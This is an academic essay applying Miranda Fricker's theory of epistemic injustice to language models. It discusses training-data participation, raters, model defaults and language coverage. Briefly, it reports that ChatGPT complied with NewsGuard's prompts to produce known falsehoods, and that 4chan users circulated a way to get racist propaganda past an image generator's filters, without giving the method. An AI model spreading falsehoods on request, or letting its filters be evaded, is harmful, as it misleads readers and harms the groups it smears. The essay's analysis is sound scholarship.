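# Epistemic injustice and hermeneutical marginalisation in the outputs of language models

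## Fricker's account of epistemic injustice

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower. The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the term its present meaning in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice: Power and the Ethics of Knowing*, which describes two kinds. Testimonial injustice happens when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than the evidence warrants because of prejudice about who the speaker is. Hermeneutical (interpretive) injustice happens when people cannot make an important part of their experience understood because the shared stock of concepts has a gap with an unfair origin. Philosophers have since applied these ideas to many groups, including patients, asylum seekers and colonised peoples. More recently, researchers have applied them to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which describe some social groups less well than others and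 often attach particular political views to a religion, a gender or an ethnicity.

### Power, prejudice and credibility

In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) defines social power as a socially situated capacity to control what other people do. A traffic warden exercises it actively by writing a ticket, and passively when the possibility of a ticket stops a driver from parking on double yellow lines. Power can also operate without anyone exercising it. For example, a group may gradually stop voting for complex social reasons, even though no person or institution prevents its members from doing so.

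Identity power is the form of social power that depends on shared ideas of what it is to be a woman or a man, gay or straight, a gentleman or a tradesman. Fricker illustrates it with a scene from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, in which Marge Sherwood suspects Tom Ripley of murdering Herbert Greenleaf's son. Greenleaf silences her by saying that there is female intuition, and then there are facts. He may mean it kindly, and neither of them has to believe the idea of women behind the remark, because identity power works through a shared social imagination and can influence people against their own beliefs. Identity power can also work without an agent. For example, members of the non-voting group may stay at home because they do not see themselves as the political sort.

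Identity power enters conversation because hearers rely on stereotypes to judge quickly whether to believe someone. Fricker does not object to this as such. For her, a stereotype is simply a widely held association between a group and an attribute. It becomes prejudicial, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* entry, when it resists counter-evidence because of an ethically bad feeling about the group. If a prejudicial stereotype lowers a speaker's credibility, the speaker is wronged and the hearer may miss knowledge.

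Fricker's central example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a young black man in Alabama in 1935, is accused of raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer, Atticus Finch, proves that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been disabled since a machinery accident in his boyhood. The all-white jury convicts him anyway. Fricker dwells on a moment in the cross-examination when Robinson says that he did odd jobs for Ewell, unpaid, because he felt sorry for her. A black man in that courtroom is not supposed to pity a white woman, and his honest answer destroys any trust the jurors had begun to feel. It matters to Fricker's reading that the jurors sincerely believe he is guilty. Prejudice has distorted their judgement of the evidence itself, which is why Finch ends his speech by murmuring a plea that they believe Robinson.

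Fricker does not count misplaced doubt as testimonial injustice unless it stems from prejudice. Suppose an ethicist looks up an academic online, finds him listed under medical sciences and takes him for a medic. When he attacks a position in her specialism, she discounts his opinion. He is in fact an ethicist employed in a medical department. He has received less credibility than he deserved, but she has done him no testimonial injustice, because her error was innocent. Fricker then varies the case so that the web search was hopelessly careless. The ethicist is now at fault as an inquirer, but she still has not insulted or undermined him as a knower. Testimonial injustice requires an ethical fault in the hearer's judgement, which Fricker locates in prejudice. She concedes that the point is largely terminological and that others may prefer to speak of a weak form of testimonial injustice.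 The distinction still matters, because showing that a hearer underrated someone does not establish testimonial injustice without an account of how the hearer came to do so.

The misjudgement must also be sincere. Fricker (2017), in *Evolving Concepts of Epistemic Injustice*, returns to *Ripley* to show this. Ripley exploits Greenleaf's sexism with well-placed remarks about Marge, though he knows her suspicion is sound. His conduct is wicked, but it is not testimonial injustice because he does not misjudge her. Greenleaf does commit testimonial injustice, because he sincerely misjudges her. His lack of intent does not excuse him, because Fricker considers prejudiced thinking almost always culpable to some degree.

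Fricker also accepts the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's proposal to extend the account to cases where the prejudice lies in a procedure. For example, a court might keep calling the same white men as expert witnesses because nobody has updated its list for years. Experts missing from the list suffer an injustice before they speak, because nobody seeks their views. Fricker adds that a purely structural case must be pre-emptive in this way, because once an excluded expert speaks, a particular hearer receives their words well or badly.

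### Carmita Wood and the missing concept

Fricker (2006), in *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation*, described the other kind of injustice a year before the book. It occurs before anyone weighs the speaker's word. Her main case comes from *In Our Time*, Susan Brownmiller's memoir of the American women's movement, and Clanchy (2023), in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*, gives more of the history. Carmita Wood took a job in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966 and five years later became the first woman to work there as administrative assistant. The promotion brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor who would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers. By 1974 the stress had given her chronic arm pain that several doctors could not relieve. The university refused her a transfer, so she resigned and applied for unemployment benefit.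 When an official asked why she had left, she could say only that her reasons were personal, and the Department of Labor rejected her claim.

In 1975 Wood told her story to Lin Farley, a former colleague, and to Farley's consciousness-raising group, where women compared experiences that each had thought were private. Every woman there had been through something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting, needed a name for its subject, and chose "sexual harassment".

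The concept Wood needed at the benefits office was missing from the collective hermeneutical resource. In *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, Fricker (2016) explains this resource as the stock of meanings that just about anyone in a society can draw on and expect just about anyone else to understand, as distinct from concepts that a particular group may use among its own members. Wood could have said that the professor made her uncomfortable, but an analysis by the philosopher Rachel Fraser, which Clanchy adapts, explains why that would not have helped. On this analysis, a concept fits a speaker's purpose to the extent that the hearer will readily draw the conclusions the speaker needs from it. An official in 1974 was unlikely to infer "she had good reason to resign and should have her benefit" from "he made me uncomfortable". That conclusion follows much more readily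 from "he sexually harassed me". A gap in the collective resource need not be a missing word, since an available concept that misdescribes the experience can block the same inference.

### From exclusion to injustice

A gap in shared concepts is not by itself an injustice. Fricker gives the example of a person whose social behaviour is impaired by a medical condition that nobody yet understands. Other people misread the patient, who is harmed as a result, but Fricker calls this bad luck. Wood's case differs because the gap came from hermeneutical marginalisation, the central concept in Fricker's theory.

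Members of a group are hermeneutically marginalised when they participate unequally in the practices that generate social meanings about some significant area of social experience. Oliveira, in *Hermeneutic Injustices*, quotes Fricker's description of marginalisation as a moral and political notion that indicates "subordination and exclusion from some practice that would have value for the participant". Fricker's examples are journalism, politics, academia and law. She treats the condition as socially coerced, so people who freely stay out of these professions do not count as marginalised.

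By this definition, marginalisation is a matter of who takes part and on what terms, not a property of texts. A newspaper can print a spiteful column about barristers without marginalising them in this sense, because they have ample means of answering back. A fair and perceptive article about women by a male reporter in 1970 would not have changed women's share in journalism. Texts can be evidence of marginalisation, because exclusion tends to affect what gets written, but establishing it requires finding out who was in the newsroom, the legislature and the lecture hall.

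From this starting point Fricker reaches Wood's injustice in four steps:

1. Women at the time held subordinate places in the meaning-making professions or had no access to them, and this was a symptom of their wider lack of social power.
2. People try hardest to understand the things it serves them to understand.
3. The men who dominated those professions had nothing to gain from a concept that would turn what passed for flirting into a serious wrong. They did not develop one, and the shared stock of concepts kept its gap.
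4. The gap harmed Wood as a woman, that is, as a member of a socially powerless group. The harm was therefore discriminatory, and a discriminatory harm is an injustice.

These steps need different kinds of support. Historians can count how many editors and legislators were women. The principle that understanding follows interest is a generalisation about motives. In *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?*, Clanchy (2023) thinks it false as stated, because people who badly mistake their own interests will still work to understand what they believe serves them. Clanchy rewrites the principle in terms of believed interests, and the explanation still holds, since few men of the period thought they had any stake in seeing such conduct as wrong. The claim about the gap implies that the concept would have circulated sooner if women had taken an equal part. The best evidence for this is how quickly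 a group of women named it once they had compared experiences. The verdict of discrimination is a moral judgement on the gap and adds nothing to the account of how it arose.

The two kinds of injustice also reinforce each other. Fricker argues that when hearers persistently discount a group's word, its reports and ideas fail to reach the common pool, so prejudice in individual conversations deepens the group's marginalisation. Its members are then more likely to be unable to explain an experience to a teacher, an employer or a jury when they urgently need to.

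### An injustice with no perpetrator

The professor wronged Wood by harassing her, but Fricker blames nobody for the failure of understanding at the benefits office. The official may have been trying in earnest to understand Wood. Fricker's 2016 paper describes hermeneutical injustice as "a purely structural phenomenon with no individual perpetrator". Fricker insists on this point in 2017 because readers might otherwise conclude that reasonable effort and good faith from everyone would solve the problem. Attentive listening reduces it a little, but eliminating it would take enough social equality to stop new areas of marginalisation from forming.

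The philosopher José Medina has objected that hearers often collude in hermeneutical injustice by declining to listen properly, and that it therefore has perpetrators. Fricker accepts that hearers collude but rejects the conclusion. In her view, someone who is culpable for part of a broader injustice is the perpetrator of that part only. This is partly a decision about how to use the word "perpetrator", but it also protects the substantive claim that hermeneutical injustice can occur when every individual in the exchange is blameless, whereas testimonial injustice requires prejudice in a hearer or a procedure.

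Fricker also distinguishes missing concepts from missing facts. The philosopher Charles Mills uses the term "white ignorance" for the failure of white people, as a group, to take in certain truths about their black compatriots. One of Fricker's examples comes from the writers Mike and Trevor Phillips, who observed that British films about the Second World War left out black Caribbean and African soldiers, "as if they had never existed". White audiences had the concepts to understand that such soldiers had fought, but did not know that they had. Fricker therefore does not count the case as hermeneutical injustice, which always involves some lack of shared concepts. She allows that white ignorance can also be hermeneutical injustice, but only where suppressing the knowledge has also suppressed the necessary concepts.

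### Whose marginalisation counts

Clanchy restates Fricker's account as four conditions. A person, A, suffers a hermeneutical injustice if and only if:

1. A has an interest in something about themselves being intelligible to someone, B, who may be another person or A.
2. A gap in the collective hermeneutical resource hinders A's attempt to make it intelligible, and the interest goes unsatisfied.
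3. The gap results from the hermeneutical marginalisation of some group.
4. A is a member of that group.

Wood meets all of these conditions. Clanchy wants to drop the membership condition, and argues from one of Fricker's own examples. In Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, Joe, a journalist, telephones the police about Jed Parry, who has the delusion that Joe loves him and is determined to convert him to Christianity. Parry rings at all hours and is standing outside during the call. The officer asks whether Parry has hurt Joe, threatened him or his property, or tried to blackmail him. Parry has done none of these things, so the officer replies that trying to convert someone is not against the law and ends the call. Parry's behaviour escalates to attempted murder. Fricker counts this as a hermeneutical injustice, but an "incidental" one, a one-off outside the general pattern of social power,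 whereas Wood's was "systematic".

Joe is a problem for the membership condition because he is an educated, straight white man who works in one of the professions that Fricker lists as makers of public meaning. To keep him within the condition, she has to say that he is marginalised on this one matter, on the ground that the officer trivialises what he reports. Clanchy points out that the trivial interpretations come at the end of the call, after the misunderstanding has happened, so the supposed cause comes after its effect. It is also unclear what concept-making practice the officer could be excluding Joe from. By 2016 Fricker was herself qualifying Joe's marginalisation with "if any".

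Clanchy's own explanation is that Joe suffers collateral damage from the exclusion of women, who make up the majority of stalking victims but had little say in what "stalking" came to mean. In 1976 the *Washington Post* used the word for a serial killer's habit of following women just before he murdered them. Reviewers then applied it to horror films, and the influential ones were written and directed by men. California passed the first American law against stalking in 1990, after a fan killed the actress Rebecca Schaeffer, and its mostly male legislature did not try to investigate the ordinary problem. By the end of 1993 every state had a law on the same model. In 2012 a British parliamentary inquiry found that people there also thought of stalking as something that happens to the famous. An officer who thought of stalking this way would hardly have recognised it in the case of Joe, a male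 journalist pestered by a religious enthusiast, even if Joe had used the word.

This history establishes fairly well who shaped the concept, but we can only infer what women would have made of it. Clanchy has another argument that does not depend on the historical record. Clanchy imagines a man called Smith whose boss sexually harasses him at a New England university in the early 1970s. Smith resigns, claims unemployment benefit, and meets the same incomprehension as Wood. Clanchy stipulates that the hermeneutical gap comes wholly from the marginalisation of groups to which Smith does not belong. It is hard to see why Wood would have suffered a hermeneutical injustice but Smith would not. Clanchy therefore redraws Fricker's distinction, so that an injustice is systematic when the wronged person belongs to the group whose marginalisation produced the gap, and incidental otherwise.

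Clanchy sees why some readers will feel that a man who had worked to keep women out of journalism would deserve to be in Joe's position, but disagrees because being misunderstood does nothing to hold him to account. The account keeps Fricker's causal condition, so if no group's marginalisation had caused the gap, Joe would have been harmed but would not have suffered an injustice. On both Fricker's and Clanchy's versions, anyone who alleges hermeneutical injustice has to trace the gap to someone's exclusion from the making of concepts.

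### Earlier Black feminist work

Berenstain's *White Feminist Gaslighting* (2020) criticises Fricker more harshly, arguing that Black women had worked out much of the theory long before her. The critic Hortense Spillers wrote in 1984 about a "lexical gap" where an understanding of Black women's sexuality should be, and Black domestic workers in John Gwaltney's oral histories described the sexual coercion they met in white households as an abuse of power. Berenstain objects that Fricker mentions none of this and, by treating harassment as a matter of gender alone, hides how race, poverty and immigration status expose some women to it more than others. Berenstain also rejects the idea that the misunderstood patient suffers from bad luck, because the patient's difficulties reflect the way medicine treats disabled people.

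The evidence about Wood herself favours Berenstain. Fricker wrote that Wood could not make adequate sense of her treatment even to herself. Yet Wood had complained about the professor to his superior before she left, and at her hearing she called him a "dirty old man" who treated women as inferior beings. She seems to have understood him well enough, but the people who could have helped her did not understand what she told them. For this reason, Clanchy rests the case on the exchange with the benefits official. Clanchy also grants that Fricker had precursors, citing the Black feminist Anna Julia Cooper, who wrote in 1892. Wood's race is uncertain too. Clanchy describes her as Black, while Berenstain cites a 1940 census entry under her maiden name that lists her as white.

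### How a language model is made and prompted

A language model is a program that calculates which words are likely to follow a given text. Its developers first train it on an enormous collection of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions come close to what the writers wrote. They then use preference training, in which people, or other programs in their place, compare the model's answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer these raters prefer. Users steer the finished model with a prompt, the text to which it responds. Researchers who study identity often use a persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer as a person with a stated identity, such as a Muslim woman of sixty or a Hindu student, and then compare the model's answers across identities.

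## How hermeneutical marginalisation can reach a language model

Fricker's examples are about people, such as jurors, a police officer and an official in a benefits office. Applying her account to a language model requires deciding which role the model plays. It can act as a hearer who fails to understand someone, or as a speaker who describes a group to others. It can also become part of the shared stock of concepts that hearers and speakers draw on. Different people may be harmed in each case.

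### Hearer, speaker and shared stock

When a user describes an experience to a model and gets a reply, the model is the hearer and the user is the one at risk of hermeneutical injustice. Clanchy's first condition for that injustice is that the user has an interest in being intelligible to someone, whether another person or herself. Few people need a chatbot's understanding for its own sake, but the condition holds if the program acts for an office or a person, or if the user is trying to make sense of her own life. Miragoli (2024), in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, invents a case of each. Negasi, an Ethiopian seeking asylum in Germany, tells the truth to a fully automated procedure, which rejects his application. Irina, a girl beginning to have feelings for other girls, searches online for help and finds mostly sexualised material written from a heterosexual point of view.

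Neither case involves a chatbot, though a chatbot could easily fill the same role. Miragoli supposes that the asylum program has learned from its data to assume that Black people are prone to deceit, so Negasi's problem is credibility, whereas Irina's case is closer to Clanchy's second condition, a gap in shared concepts that leaves her interest unsatisfied. Many failures by a machine hearer fit neither description. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, mention a study in which African American users struggled to control voice-activated devices unless they changed the way they spoke. That fault is discriminatory, but the devices failed to recognise their pronunciation, and any neighbour would have understood what the users meant.

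When a model acts as a speaker, the people its answers could harm most are usually absent from the conversation. If a landlord asks about immigrants, for example, the answer affects tenants who will never see it. On Clanchy's conditions, the answer alone is not yet a hermeneutical injustice, because nobody has tried and failed to explain anything. The injustice occurs later, if the landlord has absorbed a distorting concept and misunderstands a tenant because of it. Radi (2022), in *Injusticia hermenéutica*, would place the injustice earlier, because Radi treats it as a state of affairs and not an event. Otherwise, Radi argues, Carmita Wood would stop being a victim whenever she fell asleep, and a society could prevent the injustice by keeping people too busy to think about their lives. On that view, a distorting concept already wrongs the group once many readers have absorbed it, provided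 the other conditions hold.

A model's output can also enter the collective hermeneutical resource. Newspapers and encyclopedias help determine which meanings become widely shared, and Kay and colleagues argue that generative models will do the same if people treat them as they treat encyclopedias or web search. A model can then contribute to a wrong against people who have never used one. For this to happen, the outputs have to keep a needed concept out of general use or replace it with a distorting one, which takes many answers with the same slant and many readers who rely on them. Showing that this has happened therefore requires evidence of how people use the models as well as of what the models produce.

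Whether Clanchy's third condition is met remains unsettled in all three roles. A useless reply or an ugly description might come from a programming error. Calling the result a hermeneutical injustice requires tracing it to some group's unequal part in making the model or its training text. On Fricker's original account, the person harmed must also belong to that group.

### Where unequal participation enters

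The most familiar route is through the people who write the training text. Miragoli takes the usual figures from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early model, on pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. A 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors put the share of women and girls between 8.8 and 15 per cent. The figures are old, but they measure who takes part, and Fricker defines hermeneutical marginalisation in terms of participation. They do not show coercion, and people who freely stay away from Reddit do not count as marginalised. Miragoli also cites an ethnographic study of Twitter that comes closer to showing coercion. It found that targets of online discrimination were more likely to have their accounts suspended than the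 people responsible for it.

Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, go further and count unequal capture in training data as hermeneutical marginalisation in itself. They reason that a predictive system is a resource for understanding the world, and that a group whom the data capture poorly cannot contribute to it on equal terms. This argument conflates being captured in the data with contributing to them. Police files and newspaper reports may describe a group in great detail even if none of its members wrote any of them. To measure participation, researchers would have to count the texts that a group's members wrote as well as those that mention the group.

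Some people have little chance to contribute because of the language they write in. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, compared the offline strength of 7,613 languages with their presence online. Their offline score combines the number of first-language speakers with a rating of how securely each generation passes the language on. The online score draws on 159 billion web pages, 64 million Wikipedia articles and several collections of datasets, models and archives. About 2,000 languages, or 27 per cent, scored above the median offline and below it online, concentrated in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and the Indigenous regions of the Americas. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers and very little online text, while Icelandic, with about 320,000, has a disproportionate amount. Khanna and Li describe all 2,000 as languages with millions of speakers,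 but their scores don't show this, since a language can be above the median and still be small. They also measured the web and not the behaviour of any model. Their counts do establish that writing in many healthy languages hardly reaches the places where developers gather text.

Khanna and Li rely on Helm and colleagues for the step from scarcity to injustice. In 2024, Helm and colleagues named a built-in preference for particular languages "language modelling bias". They argue that such systems are precise in the languages of dominant groups and much less able to express concepts that matter to marginalised communities. This is closer to Fricker's concern than a complaint about clumsy translation would be. Khanna and Li add an example that reverses Wood's difficulty, which was that other people lacked her concepts. If the isiZulu training text has no words for dinosaurs or evolution, a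 model cannot support a scientific discussion in isiZulu, and the speakers lack access to other people's concepts.

After collecting the text, developers pay people to label data and rate answers. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, points out that much of this work goes to poorer countries, where workers sort images under headings, correct classifications and judge whether answers are true and clear. Their intellectual work is invisible and uncredited in the finished product. They also work with categories that other people chose. In ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled pictures, the categories are English ones, and 45 per cent of the images come from the United States, compared with 2.2 per cent from China and India. A worker in Kenya who files pictures under those categories has no say in the concepts, so a diverse workforce does not by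 itself end anyone's hermeneutical marginalisation. Kay and colleagues also suggest that misunderstandings common to a whole culture pass through preference training unnoticed, presumably because the raters share them.

Developers also decide how a model responds by default, when the user gives no special instructions. In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT four questions, including "What gives life to the body?" and "How does fatherhood shape children?" The Akan people of West Africa have concepts that answer these questions. *Okra* is what gives life to the body, and *ntoro* is a spiritual inheritance from the father. None of ChatGPT's answers mentioned either concept. Mollema objects that the default always leaves such concepts out, but grants that a model can define them and does not want Akan answers to be the default for everyone. The answers illustrate Mollema's objection, but four questions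 to one system are too few to test it. An answer that relied on *okra* would also have confused a reader who didn't know the concept.

Some defaults seem to be deliberate decisions. When reporters asked the Chinese model DeepSeek about the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, it replied that it could not answer, which suggests that someone had imposed a rule. Milano and Prunkl describe a similar arrangement on social media, where platforms moderate posts under rigid categories that the people most affected cannot change. Most chatbot users cannot change a model's defaults either.

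### When the concept is already in the training text

In 1974 the benefits official lacked the concept of sexual harassment because hardly anyone had it. By contrast, the training text of a present-day model contains a great deal of writing by feminists, disability activists and gay and transgender people, including the concepts they made for their own use. This might suggest that nothing is missing and that hermeneutical injustice cannot arise.

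Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, uses "hermeneutical dissent" for cases where a marginalised group has worked out its own concepts for an experience that the wider society still cannot interpret. Tyler Ford, for example, is agender, which means having no gender. Ford and many people in LGBTQ+ communities understand this, but strangers still look for clues to a gender category in Ford's body. Three critics of Fricker, José Medina, Rebecca Mason and Kristie Dotson, argued that her theory could not deal with such cases. Medina took the collective hermeneutical resource to be the pool of every concept that any group has. Mason and Dotson took Fricker to mean that there is only one set of concepts, on which everybody depends. On either reading, a gap in the collective resource means that nobody has the concept, so neither reading fits the case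 of Ford, who does have it.

Fricker replied in 2016 that the collective resource holds only what people have in common, and Goetze builds on that reply. If each group's concepts form a set, the collective resource is the union of those sets on Medina's reading and their intersection on Fricker's. On Fricker's reading, a concept that one group uses every day can therefore be missing from the collective resource. For Goetze, the basic harm is that an important experience is unintelligible at a crucial moment, either to the person who has it or to the person she is addressing. Wendy Sanford suffered the first form of this harm, because she did not understand her depression after childbirth and blamed herself for it until she attended a feminist seminar. The activists who taught her about postpartum depression already had the concept, but people elsewhere could still fail to understand them.

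A large training text resembles the union, or at least the part of it that people have put online, because it includes specialist forums as well as national newspapers. A concept can therefore appear in the training text without belonging to the intersection, which is where the gap that concerns Fricker lies. For example, the text can include Ford's account of being agender even though Ford's doctor has never heard of the idea. But a model can also help move a concept from one group's stock towards everyone's, since a doctor who asks a chatbot what "agender" means may get a fair explanation in seconds.

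Milano and Prunkl separate three stages at which understanding can break down. A concept has to form, the wider society has to take it up, and people have to apply it to the right cases. They illustrate the last stage with Aimee, a character in the television series *Sex Education*, who knows what sexual assault is but does not recognise that a man on a bus has assaulted her. A language model could fail similarly. It might define postpartum depression correctly when asked but respond to a new mother's description of her misery with advice about time management. Researchers could distinguish a missing concept from a failure to apply it by asking the model about the concept by name and then describing the experience without the name. If the model fails only on the second prompt, its training text did contain the concept, and adding more text about it may not help.

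Several philosophers have likewise located the fault in hearers' failure to take up concepts, rather than in a lack of concepts. Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, argues that an account built around missing concepts is too narrow because it overlooks an important species of the injustice. Dotson calls it contributory injustice when hearers rely on concepts unfit for understanding what someone has to contribute, although better ones are available. Gaile Pohlhaus, quoted by Mollema, says such hearers engage in "willful hermeneutical ignorance", because they refuse the better concepts. Medina adds, in Goetze's summary, that the speakers are harmed by what the hearers fail to learn. Medina's term "meta-blindness", which Ramsoomair (2025) takes up in *Pressing Matters*, covers people who are unaware that they have failed to see something.

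Only someone who could have done otherwise can refuse, so the charge of refusal has to fall on a person or an organisation rather than a model. Kay and colleagues direct it at developers, who they think are likely to be slow to notice this sort of failure and slow to correct it even when they have evidence, but they do not document a case. Establishing one would require knowing who complained, what the company knew and what it then did. Dotson's own theory allows an explanation that depends less on individual choices. *Resisting Epistemic Oppression* describes her idea of "epistemological resilience", in which a whole system of knowledge resists change despite counter-evidence. A company might fix every complaint it receives and still judge complaints by standards that filter out the important ones. That is harder to prove than a refusal, and it also means that finding no one at fault would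 not rule out the problem.

### What the proposed injustices explain

Writers on AI have coined many names for these failures. The table sets out the main proposals and what each has behind it.

| Proposal | What goes wrong | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified testimonial injustice (Kay and colleagues) | A model spreads prejudiced accounts from its training text, and people believe them over those whom they discredit | Tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 |
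| Manipulative testimonial injustice (Kay and colleagues) | People use a model to fabricate such accounts | A journalistic investigation of an image generator |
| Generative hermeneutical ignorance (Kay and colleagues) | A model misportrays a group for want of cultural understanding | A blogger's analysis of one set of images |
| Hermeneutical access injustice (Kay and colleagues) | What people can find out depends on their language or identity | Comparison of GPT-3.5's answers across languages |
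| Generative hermeneutical erasure (Mollema) | A community loses its own concepts as it comes to rely on models that leave them out | Conceptual argument and four questions to ChatGPT |
| Epistemic conformism (Miragoli) | A system treats information as relevant only because it is common | Conceptual argument, with figures on who writes online |
| Loss of epistemic friction (Ramsoomair) | Fluent output hides misunderstandings that would have made people question their assumptions | Conceptual argument |
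| Epistemic fragmentation (Milano and Prunkl) | People cannot compare what a system shows them, so they miss the pattern | Conceptual argument, with documented cases of biased profiling |
| Language modelling bias (Helm and colleagues) | Systems express some communities' concepts far better than others' | Argument, to which Khanna and Li add counts of online text |

The two testimonial forms have the most striking numbers but fit Fricker's account least well. In January 2023 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, gave ChatGPT 100 prompts based on known falsehoods. The version built on GPT-3.5 complied with 80 of them, and in March GPT-4 complied with all 100. One response presented China's internment of Uyghurs as vocational training, and another repeated the claim that grieving families from the Parkland school shooting were hired actors. Both contradict witnesses who deserve to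 be believed. But NewsGuard asked for falsehoods, so its results show how readily the models of 2023 complied, and Kay and colleagues call the exercise a simulation. They also hold that the wrong depends on people trusting the machine too much, which NewsGuard did not measure.

Fricker's point about Tom Ripley applies to deliberate fabrication. Someone who knowingly fabricates a smear isn't misjudging anyone, so testimonial injustice occurs only if an audience believes the smear and then discounts the word of its targets. For example, after Microsoft released an image generator in 2023, users of the forum 4chan shared a guide to getting racist propaganda past the generator's filters, and journalists at Bellingcat confirmed that the method worked.

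Access injustice has better evidence, but much of it concerns facts rather than concepts. Researchers asked GPT-3.5 in several languages about particular airstrikes. It gave lower average death tolls in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language, for a strike on alleged Kurdish militants, and lower ones in Hebrew than in Arabic for Israeli strikes. Fricker distinguishes missing facts from missing concepts, and by that distinction this is not hermeneutical injustice, because readers of Turkish or Hebrew have all the concepts they need to understand a death toll. The smiling figures that Kay and colleagues discuss are a better candidate. Asked for group selfies from the past, the image generator Midjourney gave Native Americans and Japanese warriors the same broad American grin, and put Spanish conquistadors next to beaming Aztecs. It imposed one culture's facial expressions on the others.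 However, the case rests on a single slideshow and doesn't involve anyone trying to explain something.

Miragoli offers a mechanism for such results. Machine learning depends on patterns that recur in data, so a system handles common material well and rare material badly. Miragoli accepts that this kind of conformism is neutral, since the rare view might belong to climate scientists or to neo-Nazis. It becomes unjust when material is rare because a group has been excluded. The mechanism needs qualifying for language models, though, because some chatbots can define *ntoro* despite its rarity. Mollema's distinction between what a model can define and what it uses by default suggests a weaker version, in which frequency in the training text determines which concepts a model uses unprompted.

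Mollema builds a larger prediction on those defaults, using Wittgenstein's idea of a hinge, a certainty that has to stay fixed so that people can question other things. Mollema argues that a community whose members take more and more of their questions to a model will gradually lose the concepts that used to be its hinges. One objection is that cultures overlap a good deal, since people everywhere fetch an umbrella when it looks like rain. Mollema replies that the loss affects only what is distinctive to a culture, because the overlap survives by being common. The prediction is coherent, but it is about people, so evidence about ChatGPT's answers cannot confirm it. That would take a study of whether Akan speakers who rely on chatbots use these concepts less over time.

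Other authors worry that people will lose occasions for making new concepts. Medina calls the productive tension between conflicting points of view "epistemic friction". Ramsoomair argues that two people who misunderstand each other have to stop and ask what the other meant, and may discover that they did not share an assumption. A language model tends to return a plausible answer and carry on. In her most telling example, Facebook's translation software rendered a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. She considers the objection that such errors are useful because they expose blind spots, and replies that the system does not stop to investigate them. Researchers could test her claim by counting how often a model asks what a user means, and developers could train it to ask more often.

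Milano and Prunkl argue that the loss arises because users cannot compare their experiences. In one experiment, researchers comparing Google profiles found that setting a profile to female led to fewer advertisements for highly paid jobs. A woman looking at her own screen had no way of knowing what men saw. Milano and Prunkl contrast this isolation with Lin Farley's group at Cornell, where women could discuss their experiences together. They write about profiling, but the point also applies to chatbots, whose conversations are private by design. If a model gives worse answers to people who mention a particular religion, each of them sees only their own answer and has no easy way to compare it with what others receive.

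### Whether a program can wrong anyone

One objection to this whole inquiry is that if a language model understands nothing, it cannot misunderstand anybody, so it seems odd to accuse it of an injustice.

On Fricker's account, hermeneutical injustice has no perpetrator, so it doesn't require a culprit with a mind. This answers most of the objection that language models understand nothing. A dictionary doesn't understand anything either, but its omissions can still leave someone without a word. Miragoli argues similarly in two footnotes that the argument about conformism requires only an analogy with conformist people, and takes no position on whether the system understands what it produces. Mollema makes a somewhat stronger claim, calling AI systems "quasi-knowers" that process information without comprehension or genuine choice.

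The objection is stronger against the idea of a model as hearer. A program that cannot understand anything cannot fail to understand a user in the way the official failed to understand Wood. The user instead loses the chance to be understood by whoever is relying on the program, or to understand her own experience.

It is also a serious obstacle to testimonial injustice, which requires prejudice. That prejudice can come from a procedure without a mind, as with the court's outdated list of expert witnesses, and often it can come from people too. Kay and colleagues cite the case of a prisoner whom COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, wrongly kept from parole. He gave human supervisors evidence for his case but stayed in prison. The supervisors could have listened to him, whether or not the program can wrong anyone. But misplaced faith in a computer is not prejudice, so showing a testimonial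 injustice would still require finding prejudice about his identity in their judgement or in the procedure.

### Whether the concept stretches too far

Radi does not discuss AI but raises a different worry, that the term "epistemic injustice" stops being useful when everything counts as epistemic injustice. Radi therefore sets out criteria for both words in "hermeneutical injustice". It is unjust if a group's marginalisation is arbitrary or discriminatory and the resulting gap disadvantages someone in relation to a significant experience. It is hermeneutical only if the gap makes that experience less intelligible.

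Two cases show what these conditions exclude. One writer has claimed that members of the English Defence League, a far-right organisation hostile to Islam, suffer hermeneutical injustice because public debate shuts them out. Radi answers that their exclusion is not arbitrary. In the other case, a state pretends to consult Indigenous communities about a mine after work has begun. Radi considers this a grave injustice, but everyone involved may fully understand what the communities want. Calling it hermeneutical suggests that better listening would help, when the communities need the power to stop the mine.

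The literature on AI offers many examples of what worries Radi. Mollema counts training models on copyrighted writing without credit as amplified testimonial injustice. The writers may have a strong complaint, but it is hard to find a hearer who doubted their word because of a prejudice about who they are. A model that performs badly in Swahili treats Swahili speakers unequally, and the remedy may be more Swahili text. Calling this epistemic injustice clarifies neither the inequality nor the remedy.

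Defenders of a broad vocabulary have two replies. Kay and colleagues hope that a common framework will reveal remedies that different harms share and build solidarity among the groups affected. Mollema argues that a rigid definition would itself exclude people who think about knowledge differently, and prefers categories based on family resemblance, whose members have overlapping features but no single feature common to all. Both are reasonable grounds for using a broad vocabulary when looking for problems. They do not answer Radi's practical point, because a shared label is little use if people choose the wrong remedy as a result.

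Radi's conditions can distinguish between cases that the broad vocabulary groups together. ChatGPT's failure to mention *okra* does not meet them when a tourist asks an idle question. It might meet them if a Ghanaian patient described an illness in those terms to a hospital's chatbot, the summary that reached the doctor left the meaning out, and this happened because Akan speakers had been excluded from making the system.

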